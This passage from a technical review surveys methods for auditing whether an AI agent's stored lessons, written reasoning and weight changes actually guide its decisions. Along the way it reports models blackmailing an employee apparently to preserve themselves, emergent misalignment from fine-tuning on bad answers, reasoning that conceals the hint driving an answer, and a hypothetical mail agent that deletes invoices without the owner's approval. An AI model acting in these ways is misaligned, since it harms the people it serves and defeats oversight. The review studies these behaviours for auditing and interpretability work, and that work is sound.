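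An auditor can test whether a stored lesson guides a decision by changing the lesson, holding everything else fixed and repeating the decision. Screening lessons before they enter memory doesn't show whether the agent uses them, since an agent can ignore a sound lesson. The auditor tests the agent's explanation separately, by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the decision changes too.

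### Trajectories and lessons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested four frameworks that store experience without changing the model's weights. They distinguish raw experience (full records, or trajectories, of earlier successful attempts) from condensed experience (general lessons a model has drawn from past attempts). ExpeL collects both kinds in advance and then stops updating its memory. The other three, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, keep updating theirs as they work. ReasoningBank stores only lessons, and a team of agents shares G-Memory.

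The nine environments are four sets of knowledge questions (HotpotQA, FEVER, GPQA-Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro), two of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and Game of 24), simulated housework (ALFWorld) and two collections of web tasks (WebArena and WebShop). The experiments used 13 language models, six of them closed and seven of them versions of the open model Qwen3. The abstract also gives this total, but the description of the set-up gives 10, despite listing all 13. Each framework ran on only some of these models.

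| Intervention | On trajectories | On lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keep the heading and delete the steps | Keep the heading and delete the lessons |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Garble key parts of the text |
| Irrelevant | Insert trajectories from unrelated tasks | Insert general remarks unrelated to the task |
| Filler | Not used | Insert strings of symbols |

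G-Memory running on Qwen3-235B completed 78.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks with its memory intact. Replacing a set of human-curated trajectories with irrelevant ones reduced this to 47.8 percent. Emptying the trajectories that the agents had collected themselves lowered the completion rate by 6.8 percentage points. When symbols replaced the lessons, the agents still completed 77.6 percent of the tasks.

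Of ALFWorld's 134 tasks, the agent solved 41 fewer with the irrelevant trajectories and one fewer with the symbols. The first difference is far too large to be chance. If the runs are independent, the 95 percent interval around the second extends about 10 percentage points either way, so the lessons' content could still have raised the score by several points. The better evidence is that Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern in ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet on most tasks, and in six Qwen3 models of different sizes.

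An agent with good trajectories may not need lessons, but this complication doesn't affect ReasoningBank, which has no trajectories. Removing its lessons lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks. But corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols, did little harm and sometimes raised success slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit of the lessons may come from superficial features, such as having a block of text in that place, and not from their content.

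The interventions differ in strength, which complicates the comparison. In the published example of a corrupted lesson, tags such as "[CORRUPTED_561]" replace a few words, but the agent can still read the advice to look up an exact name, so even an agent that understood the lesson perfectly might behave no differently. In the example of an irrelevant trajectory, the question is where Clara Novello's father was born, but the agent searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that imitated this would fail, so the drop in success could reflect the bad example as well as the loss of a good one. Emptying the trajectories introduces no bad example, yet it also caused severe declines in ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet. The finding that agents use their trajectories is therefore better supported than the comparison with lessons.

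For knowledge questions, neither kind of experience made a clear difference. These are ExpeL's scores on 100 questions from each of two further benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts:

| Memory | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Trajectories empty | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
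| Trajectories shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Trajectories irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Lessons empty | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Lessons corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Lessons irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Lessons replaced by symbols | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

No score fell by more than 5 points or rose by more than 7, and two independent runs of 100 questions can easily differ by that much. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models answered from what they had learned in training. That is plausible, but a real memory effect of a few points would produce similar scores.

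### Flat scores and changed actions

Zhao and colleagues define faithful use of experience as a change in behaviour when the experience changes, but they mainly measure task success. Behaviour can change without changing the success rate, because helpful and harmful effects can cancel out, as with the skill documents.

Lessons changed what agents did in some WebArena tasks, where ReasoningBank succeeded without lessons and failed with them. With the two Qwen3 models studied, distraction from the user's goal accounted for 61 to 87 percent of these failures, depending on the type of website. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it accounted for 19 to 45 percent, and the rest came from relying on wrong assumptions or jumping to conclusions.

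In one case, a user asked what refund to expect, including shipping, for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent with lessons cited a stored lesson that advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, and answered from the list of orders. The agent without lessons opened the details page and reported $365.42. The evaluation counted only the second answer as a success. That label seems to be wrong, because the answer concerns order 170, which another of the paper's examples dates to May 2023, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022. The lesson probably affected whether the agent opened the page, though a single pair of runs can't exclude chance.

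A gradient-based score, which estimates how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the model's output, was also low for lessons. Zhao and colleagues computed it only for the prompt just before the final action, so it would miss a lesson that had sent the agent to the wrong page ten steps earlier. In the early layers, the score rose when the lessons were empty, so it reflects more than the model's use of their content.

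These results support the conclusion that garbling the lessons often had little net effect on success, but the lessons may still have influenced behaviour. To find out, an auditor has to compare actions directly. *ConMem* (2026) comes closer to this by generating each answer with and without a memory, then judging separately whether the answer improved and whether the memory altered it. The judge still has to decide from the two texts whether the memory or chance made them differ. Answers may also look right for the wrong reason, and *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitoring answers often misses memories that no longer fit the situation.

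### Two pasts and the same present

Comparing actions throughout a run is difficult because two runs that diverge soon face different situations. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) tested a web agent by removing its chosen action from its options and letting it continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28.1 percent of pairs. Any later difference may come from the page the agent sees rather than from its memory, so a clean test of memory needs two versions of the agent facing the same decision.

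Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, designed such a test for robots, the Counterfactual Memory Audit. The Put Back task starts with a block in one of two trays. A robot lifts the block out and later has to put it back where it came from. Both trays are empty by then, so the camera can't show which one is right. The researchers create two histories, one for each tray, and let each update the robot's memory in the usual way. They then put the robot in the same situation after each history and check that the two situations match exactly, including the images, the robot's readings of its own position, the instruction, the controller's state and the clocks. The policy chooses an action once with each memory, using the same random seed.

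The audit includes a pair only if both histories were legal, both memories updated correctly and the two present situations match. The researchers apply this rule without looking at the robot's actions, and they never replace an excluded pair after seeing an action. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, discard pairs in which memory made no difference and keep those in which it did.

They save both actions and then score each one. Let A₀ and A₁ be the actions taken with the memories of history 0 and history 1. Y₀(A₀) is +1 if A₀ moves the block towards the tray that history 0 calls for, −1 if it moves towards the other tray and 0 if the direction is unclear. Y₁(A₁) does the same for history 1. The audit's measure of correct choice is

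F = average of ½ × [Y₀(A₀) + Y₁(A₁)]

A robot that always heads for one tray chooses correctly under one history and incorrectly under the other, so its F is 0 no matter how much the details of its movements change. The audit also measures how much each action advances the correct outcome and whether the robot chooses correctly with both memories under every seed.

The researchers applied the audit to a policy called Mem-0 on two tasks, Put Back and Swap. In Swap, the robot exchanges two identical-looking blocks using three trays, and the researchers examined a late decision about which empty tray to use.

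| | Put Back | Swap, late decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Average size of the change | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Choices that matched the history | 72.9% | 50% |
| F | 0.529 | 0 |
| Pairs correct every time | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

Changing Mem-0's memory changed the robot's action in every pair, by about the same amount in both tasks. In Put Back, the change was usually in the right direction. In Swap, the robot moved slightly differently with each memory but always chose the same tray. Measuring only whether actions changed would have suggested that memory guided Mem-0 in both tasks. Ordinary success rates would have been just as misleading, since Mem-0 had completed 20 of 20 Put Back trials and 19 of 20 Swap trials before the audit.

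Even in Put Back, the average obscures a large difference between targets. The robot chose correctly 86.5 to 97.9 percent of the time for three of the four targets but only 11.5 percent for the fourth. The researchers never varied the target's location on its own, so they don't claim that location caused the failures.

Two histories may also differ in ways irrelevant to the task. To check whether such differences affected the robot's choices, the researchers gave it histories with the same origin tray but different detours. The detours made almost no difference (75.3 and 75.7 percent correct). The researchers also set a margin in advance and required the whole confidence interval for the detours' effect to fall inside it. This is a stricter standard than finding no significant difference, and the tests of corrupted lessons would have benefited from it.

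Mem-0 can use its memory, despite its poor result in Swap. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the stored history during Put Back episodes. Mem-0 succeeded in 47 of 48 continuations when they rebuilt its own history. When they inserted a history that pointed to the opposite target, the robot went for that target in all 48 continuations and never succeeded. In Swap episodes, Mem-0 succeeded in 26 of 36 cases with its memory intact and in 6 when the memory was erased. Later restoring only a 4,096-byte part of the erased memory raised this to 20, the same as a full rebuild.

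In trials on physical robots running retrained versions of Mem-0, five of the nine completed Put Back manipulations ended at the wrong target. These trials are hard to interpret because changing the random seed altered the robot's movements about nine times as much as swapping its memory did. The simulated decisions are artificial by design, so their error rate does not estimate how often the robot errs in ordinary use.

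An auditor can build the same kind of test for the mail agent. In one history, the owner tells the agent to ask before deleting invoices. In the other, the owner says it can delete paid invoices without asking. The agent chooses what to save from each conversation, and the auditor then gives both versions the same mailbox, the same request and, if possible, the same random draws. The agent should ask in the first case and delete without asking in the second. If it deletes without asking in both but words its report differently, memory has affected its behaviour without guiding the decision.

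### Editing the written reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an agent may mention a stored lesson in that reasoning. This text can influence the decision, because it becomes part of the input for what the model writes next. It can also just describe a decision that the model would have made without it.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tests this by changing one step of the reasoning. A second model rewrites the step to contradict the original, and the agent then continues from there, writing new later steps and a new answer. If a is the original answer, a* the new one and S their similarity in meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, the measure of dependence is

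φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

A result counts as a violation if the answers are very similar despite a strong contradiction. The framework allows several kinds of contradiction at any step, but the experiments only reversed the logic of the first step. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the similarity.

| Questions | Mean φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
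| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

The published numbers are inconsistent. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 queries but later refers to 30 audited traces with an overall violation rate of 76.7 percent. The table's rounded rates of 96 and 92 percent require at least 23 and 12 traces, or 35 in total, so the table can't describe those 30. The abstract gives 0.77 as the upper limit in factual and scientific domains, but the table gives 0.96 for science.

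The interpretation is also too strong. Khanzadeh calls the unchanged answers proof of "Reasoning Theater", but reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. In one trace, the inserted step denied that humans cause climate change, and the agent still reached its original conclusion. An agent that rejects a false statement and reasons its way back to the truth has used its written reasoning, but the test counts this as a violation. The contrast with mathematics is more informative because the model usually can't recall a mathematical answer and has to work it out.

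Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Thought Branches* because they sampled many continuations. They studied a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee, apparently to preserve itself. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They cut each one just before a given sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the outcomes when it wrote something different in that sentence's place.

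A model often returns to a deleted idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again whenever the idea reappears, and count the attempts needed before it stops returning, a measure they call resilience. They then estimate the sentence's effect from continuations in which the idea never returns. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the outcome, about the same as moving a probability from 50 to 54 percent. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

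This suggests that the model's most alarming stated reason did little to produce the blackmail. A tendency towards self-preservation could still have contributed without appearing in those sentences. The comparison also uses only continuations that happened not to contain the idea, and these may differ from the others in other ways.

Written reasoning can also influence an answer without stating the real reason for it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first few sentences of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The reasoning was thus a mediator between the hint and the answer, although reading it would not have revealed the hint.

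How much the text matters depends on the task. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, chains of two to six invented facts. When they changed one stated step, the model gave the exact answer implied by the change in 88.2 percent of cases. Checking for a predicted answer is a better test than checking for any change, since an edit can also change the answer by confusing the model. The tasks were synthetic lookups, so the figure doesn't carry over to an agent deciding what to do with someone's mail.

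### Null results and redundant reasons

An agent can have two sufficient reasons for the same decision, much as Tallam's agent had two sources of its edited style. Suppose the mail agent's instructions and its stored lesson both say to ask before deleting invoices. It asks in 95 of 100 runs when it has both or either one, and in 60 when it has neither. An auditor who only tested deleting each one separately would see no change and might conclude that the agent ignores both, even though deleting both lowers the rate of asking by 35 percentage points.

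The null result shows that deleting the lesson today wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent is unable to use the lesson. If compaction later removed the instruction, as may have happened in Yue's mailbox, the lesson would be the only thing keeping the agent from deleting invoices unasked. To detect this, the auditor has to remove both the lesson and the instruction, then restore each separately.

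A model that learned the answer to a factual question in training can give it without its trajectories, its lessons or the first step of its written reasoning. This may explain many of the null results reported by Zhao and colleagues and by Khanzadeh. Knowledge from training is harder to delete than a note, so the Counterfactual Memory Audit uses decisions that can't be settled from the present situation and general knowledge.

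When an agent can get information only from memory, the content of that memory can matter a great deal. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes agents that save notes before the program replaces their context. The researchers branched each run just after the first replacement and changed only the saved notes. Blank notes lowered success by 14.1 percentage points on average, and notes from another task in the same environment lowered it by 11.5. These agents had been trained to use memory, so others may depend less on their notes. In a robot study, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), replacing a stored fact with a different one changed all 401 decisions, although the records were carefully curated.

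Timing can also produce a null result. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the robot's history early in a Put Back episode, the robot at first showed no clear preference for either target. In every one of those runs, it later headed for the target in its history. An auditor who stopped watching after the first movements would have concluded that memory had no influence.

### Replacement text with an effect of its own

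A changed lesson can affect an agent because its meaning has changed or because it looks strange. Strings of symbols, for example, might make a model more careful or lead it to disregard the whole memory section. The test would then measure how the model handles damaged text rather than how it uses a lesson.

Macar and colleagues compared different kinds of replacement text by inserting sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into reasoning that was heading towards blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context had effects close to zero on the final decision. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point in the reasoning had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The model often ignored or quickly overrode the other insertions, so a test that used only those would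 have underestimated how much written reasoning can affect decisions.

Replacement reasoning written in the model's own style may still not match the input. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaces a navigation model's reasoning with a passage from its earlier outputs that describes an exit sign on the right, and uses the same passage for every scene. In a scene without such a sign, the model's decision may depend on how it handles the conflict between the text and the image, as well as on whether it normally follows its reasoning.

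Unnatural edits can also exaggerate an effect. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed the model's internal activations instead of its visible text, the predicted answer appeared in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 88.2 percent for text edits. They suggest the text figure may be higher because the model reacts to rereading an inconsistent transcript. Part of the gap may instead come from the internal method, which reached only 83 percent even when they used it to change the underlying fact.

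For the mail agent, the auditor can use a paraphrase to measure the effect of rewording alone. Suppose the agent asks about invoices in 90 of 100 runs with its original lesson, in 80 with a paraphrase of that lesson, and in 40 with a lesson that says to delete invoices without asking. Rewording accounts for 10 points of the 50-point drop, and the change in meaning accounts for the other 40. The agent should write both replacements itself, after conversations in which the owner gave those instructions, so that they match its usual notes in length and style.

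## Tracing a change in the model's weights

Suppose the mail agent's developer also trains its model each night on the day's sessions, much as Cursor trains Composer. After a week the agent skips approval more often, although its instructions, memory, skills and harness haven't changed. Restoring the old weights brings back the old skip rate, so the auditor knows the weights are responsible. The auditor learns little more by comparing the old and new weights, because nobody can read weights as text.

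The auditor may want to know which sessions caused the change, or what the new weights do differently when the agent makes a decision. A developer can use the first answer to fix the training data without understanding the model's internals. The second helps predict what else has changed, since skipping approval may be one sign of a broader shift.

### Leaving out one example

The reference test for the first question is leave-one-out retraining. The auditor removes one training example, trains again from the same starting weights, and measures the behaviour of both versions. Let θ stand for the trained weights, θ₋z for the weights trained without example z, and f for the behaviour, such as the skip rate on a fixed set of requests. The effect of removing z is

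f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

Checking a thousand sessions this way requires retraining the model a thousand times. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and one session's effect is usually smaller than the resulting variation between runs with the same data and settings.

Influence functions estimate the same quantity without retraining. Statisticians devised them, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017. Training reduces a loss ℓ, a measure of the model's error, averaged over n examples. The estimate is

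f(θ₋z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z)

The gradient ∇ℓ(θ, z) lists how much the loss on example z would change if each weight alone rose slightly, and ∇f(θ) does the same for the behaviour. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights. Its inverse converts the missing example's gradient into how far the weights would move without it.

The estimate can be close to the result of retraining, as a model with a single weight shows. Suppose the model predicts the average of ten numbers by minimising half the squared error. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. H is 1 and the gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula estimates that removing the 14 will lower the model's prediction by 0.9. Retraining without the 14 lowers it by 1.0, from 5 to 4.

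The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, that the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction there, and that one example has a small enough effect for a linear approximation to be accurate. Large neural networks meet these conditions only roughly, if at all. The formula also assumes that removing one example leaves the others unchanged, which fails when an agent produces its own training data.

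TracIn is a simpler method that follows the training steps instead. A step that uses example z with learning rate η, which sets the step's size, lowers f by approximately η ∇f · ∇ℓ. The example's score is the sum of these amounts over every step that used z. The method doesn't require training to have reached a minimum of the loss, but it doesn't account for how later steps may enlarge or erase the change.

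### When the agent collects its own data

In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, trains on the results, and then acts again with its new policy. One session therefore influences the weights directly, through training, and indirectly, by changing the data the agent collects later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the indirect effect by analysing one round at a time, while the data stay fixed.

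They study proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one round. Each record contains a situation s, an action a, and an "advantage" Â, an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's average. To find out what taught the agent a particular action, they use log π(a | s) as f. For learning in general, they use

f(θ) = average of log π(a | s) × Â(s, a) over the round's records

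The quantity f rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely. A record gets a positive score if training on it raises f and a negative score if training on it lowers f.

In FrozenLake, a game about crossing an icy grid, the records with the most negative scores often had a badly wrong advantage, and some marked good moves as bad. In a driving simulation, the records that most strengthened slowing down behind another car were at first any in which slowing had gone well. Later in training, they came mostly from similar traffic situations. Both findings depend on the scores being right.

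The researchers then removed the records with negative scores, repeated the round from the same starting weights, and generally got a better policy. When they filtered every round, training needed 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds to match the standard method, depending on the environment. Removing a similar number of records at random made training worse, so a smaller dataset doesn't explain the gain. When they trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small language model, to write less toxic text, filtering discarded about half of the data and cut the total running time to roughly a quarter.

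This is good evidence that the scores separate helpful records from harmful ones on average, but it doesn't show that any single record had the effect its score implies. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning. The improvement may look somewhat larger than it is, because the published curves use the best of several filtering strengths.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, supply one. Their reference test removes one use of a record, continues training to the end while the changed agent collects its own new data, and compares the final policies. To estimate the result without running it, they track the difference Δ that the removal makes to the weights. At each training step in a later round,

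new Δ = A Δ + B Δ₀

where Δ₀ is the difference when the agent collected that round's data. A represents what further training does to an existing difference, and B represents the effect of the different data.

A test on two simulated robots compared the estimates with the actual effects of removing groups of records and retraining for two rounds. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out B made almost no difference. These correlations are still weak, and two rounds leave little time for a change in the data to affect the policy. In a moon-landing game, some records that seemed harmful within one round helped over several, so a score from a single round can have the wrong sign for an auditor who wants to explain the present policy.

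B could be large for the mail agent. Once the agent stops asking for approval, its owner has no chance to refuse, so the next night's data contain no refusals to correct it. Liu and colleagues also say that the effect of changed data is not necessarily small.

Sessions can be redundant, like the mail agent's instruction and stored lesson about invoices, so the auditor should also retrain without whole groups of them, such as every session in which the owner approved a deletion within seconds.

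### Bad advice and a toxic persona

Fine-tuning a language model on bad answers in one domain, such as insecure code, may lead it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) traced this to both the training data and the model's internals.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on sets of 6,000 answers, with a correct and an incorrect set for each subject. Only the incorrect sets made the model broadly misaligned, so neither the subject nor the extra training can be the cause. In mixed datasets, mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad.

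To examine the model's internals, the researchers compared two checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights. They gave both the same prompts and recorded their activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. Activations are hard to interpret, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Each direction is called a latent, and the texts that activate it most hint at what it represents.

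Wang and colleagues selected the 1,000 latents, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning. They tested these by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations while the model runs. Ten had strong effects on misalignment. The one with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, activates on speech by morally questionable characters.

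| Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| The latent's change in activation separates all the misaligned models from the aligned ones | Correlation |
| The latent becomes more active when 5 percent of the training data is bad, while the misalignment score is still 0 | Intervention on the data, but only a correlation between the latent and later misalignment |
| Adding the direction to the original GPT-4o makes it give malicious answers | Intervention on activations |
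| Subtracting the direction from misaligned models makes them less malicious | Intervention on activations |
| After 35 steps of training on secure code, 0.1 percent of answers are misaligned | Intervention on the weights, which doesn't test the latent |

Steering the model both ways along this direction shows that the direction can control the behaviour. It doesn't show how much of the effect of fine-tuning passes through it, since the researchers increased the steering strength until up to 10 percent of answers became incoherent. To measure that, they would have to return the latent in the fine-tuned model to its original level on each prompt and see how much misalignment remained.

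Later studies add useful controls. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before training any misaligned model, and compares its interventions with random directions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the misaligned model with one trained on harmless data about the same subject, rather than with the original model, so changes due to the subject cancel out.

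Wang and colleagues also retrained a misaligned model on correct health advice, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.5 percent. This model was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code.

They describe their case as fairly easy to audit because they already knew the behaviour, could detect it readily and had to examine only a brief period of training. When nobody knows what has changed, comparing activations from before and after training can suggest where to look. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) translates the differences into the words they most resemble. An auditor who found words about speed or haste would have a hypothesis to test with steering.

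### Patching one model's activations into another

Activation patching tests whether a particular internal difference matters. The auditor gives both checkpoints the same input, copies the activations of one layer from the first into the second, and lets the second finish its computation. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) repeats this layer by layer. A common measure, which appears in *Test, then Route* (2026), is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

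R = (patched score − receiver's score) / (donor's score − receiver's score)

R is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if the receiving model now scores the same as the donor.

*Represented but misread* (2026) patches activations in both directions between a base model and its fine-tuned version. For the open model OLMo 2, the score of interest was −0.12 before fine-tuning and −0.50 after. Swapping activations at the words of the text being read moved neither model's score far towards the other's. Swapping them at layer 14, at positions after the text, moved the base model to −0.59 and the fine-tuned model to −0.02. Each shift was about 1.25 times the original gap between the models (R ≈ 1.25). Fine-tuning had apparently changed how the model used the text more than how it represented it. But each patched model overshot the score of the model that supplied the activations, so some of the effect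 came from mixing the two models.

Patching can also rule out a plausible explanation. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying one interpretable set of features from the fine-tuned model raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent. Copying a few directions along which the two models differed raised it to 73.0 percent. Those directions accounted for most of the improvement, though nobody could readily say what they represented.

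Any mixture of two models may disturb the computation, so the auditor needs a control. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) patches activations from a different arithmetic problem and, as a control, from the same problem in the other checkpoint, then subtracts the control's effect. It found no sign that later training had changed how the model represents a carried digit, but it compared only 15 pairs of problems and could have missed a moderate change.

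*Weight Patching* (2026) explains that a successful patch shows where information takes effect during a run. It doesn't identify the changed weights that produced the information, which may be in an earlier layer. To find those, the auditor has to move weights between the models, one part at a time.

### An agent that edits one tensor

In the cases so far, a training program changed the weights. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent edits its own weights. The agent, Qwen3.5-27B, does simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, with 50 steps per task and up to 512 tokens per reply. Between "days" of work, it has a "night" to read its logs, inspect its activations and write small programs that change its weights.

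On the night that produced the one edit it kept, the agent found that 1,366 of its 4,418 logged steps had ended without an action, and that all of those replies had reached the token limit. It compared its activations at the last layer for concise replies and for replies that were too long, and used the difference as a direction u. Removing this direction from the last layer's output had no clear effect, and neither did an edit at layer 48. At layer 16, removing it seemed to make replies longer, so the agent strengthened it instead:

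W → W + 10 u uᵀ W

The edit changes one of the model's 1,184 tensors, or blocks of weights. This tensor, W, produces part of layer 16's output. The edit multiplies that output's component along u by eleven and leaves its other components unchanged.

To test an edit, the agent ran two copies of itself on the same tasks, one with the edit and one without. Both copies received the same random seeds, because the seed for each reply depended only on the task, the repetition and the step number. The program reported the average paired difference and its standard error, and labelled any difference smaller than two standard errors as noise. On most nights, quick tests covered only the first few steps of at least 64 tasks, which measured wasted steps more precisely than a few complete tasks would have.

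The agent then requested a single confirmation on 256 practice tasks that it had been unable to use earlier that night. The share of steps without an action fell by 6.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. Completed tasks rose by 3.9 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so that gain was still within the range the program called noise. A much larger test by the researchers, with 48 new seeds for each held-out task, settled the matter:

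| | Unchanged | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Steps without an action | 45.9% | 39.5% |
| Tasks completed | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Attempts with ten or more wasted steps in a row | 31% | 22% |

The 95 percent interval for the rise in the task completion rate is 1.9 to 5.2 percentage points. This is a net rise, since the edit turned failure into success in 15.5 percent of paired attempts and success into failure in 11.9 percent.

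The confirmation also prevented a bad decision. On the fourth night, another edit seemed to increase the number of tasks completed in the agent's own tests, although never by more than two standard errors. The agent withdrew the edit after finding no gain on the reserved tasks.

Fan and colleagues attribute the wide effect of one small edit to a feedback loop. When a reply reaches the token limit, its last 30 characters enter the next two prompts as if they were the agent's action, which seems to make the replies to those prompts reach the limit too. The unedited agent wasted 27 percent of steps that followed a useful step and 80 percent of steps that followed six or more wasted steps in a row. The edited agent less often began by restating what "the user" wanted, an opening that often led to an overlong reply. Fewer first failures would then lead to fewer long runs of failures.

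The loop is plausible, but these percentages don't prove it. Some situations may confuse the agent for many steps, which would produce the same runs of wasted steps even if the leftover text did no harm. Replacing that text with a neutral phrase and measuring the next reply would help test this. The loop is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the edit lowered the rate of wasted steps from 80 to 74 percent even after six or more in a row.

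It is even less clear that the agent found the internal cause of its long replies. It measured u at layer 63 but used it at layer 16, where the same direction may mean something else. The formula also gives the same edit for u and −u, because it enlarges whatever component is already there, whether that component points towards concise replies or long ones. Fan and colleagues do not report a comparison with random directions at layer 16, so the tests show that the edit works but not that its effect depends on this particular direction.

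### More than one explanation can fit

Such doubts apply to internal explanations in general. Suppose a small change v to a layer's activations alters the output by Jv, where the matrix J summarises the rest of the network. If n is any change with Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect even if they point in quite different directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on five traits and found that geometrically different directions produced equivalent behaviour. Steering still worked. The study's objection is to concluding that a direction represents a concept because steering along it has the expected effect.

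More elaborate explanations have the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses a setting in which researchers can list every candidate explanation. Several circuits (sets of connected parts) reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several incompatible algorithms got perfect scores on the same intervention tests.

Those tests are based on causal abstraction, the idea that a simple algorithm explains a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The researcher has to supply the map between variables and parts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can match any algorithm to any network, so passing the test would not be evidence for the algorithm. Allowing only linear maps avoids this result, but then the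 explanation depends on the assumption that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly.

How much this matters depends on the auditor's purpose. If subtracting a direction makes the agent ask for approval again on held-out mail, the owner can use that repair without knowing what the direction represents. An auditor who wants to predict how the agent will treat a new kind of request does need to know, because two explanations that fit every test so far may predict different behaviour on that request. The auditor should look for a request on which the predictions differ and run it.

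### States the model never enters

Patching and steering can also push a model into states that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this happens with many methods. Sometimes the unusual part of the state has no effect on the rest of the network, but it can also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't ordinarily use, so the intervention gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

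In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases deliberately by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence but could become active when an intervention produced unusual activations. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them.

On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures, used to check whether patched activations looked normal, were worse than guessing at identifying patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. A better test is to restrict later neurons to values they take in ordinary runs and check whether the answer stays the same. This worked well when individual neurons were outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

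The danger was greatest when a program searched for a direction that would change the answer. On the same task, with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 percent of successful searches relied on the planted pathways. Because the researchers planted them, this figure isn't an estimate for ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, their test found signs of the problem in at most 0.8 percent of successes, though this covers only what the test can detect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the test found signs in about 30 percent of successes for one kind of search on a grammar task, but that search wasn't allowed to use the direction known to be genuine.

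This objection applies to using the edit as evidence of why the original agent wrote long replies. The gain in completed tasks still stands, because Fan and colleagues measured the edited agent in normal use, and its unusual activations are now part of how it works.

### Parts that compensate

A network can have redundant parts, just as an agent can have redundant reasons. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies backup components, which start to matter only once the main circuit is removed.

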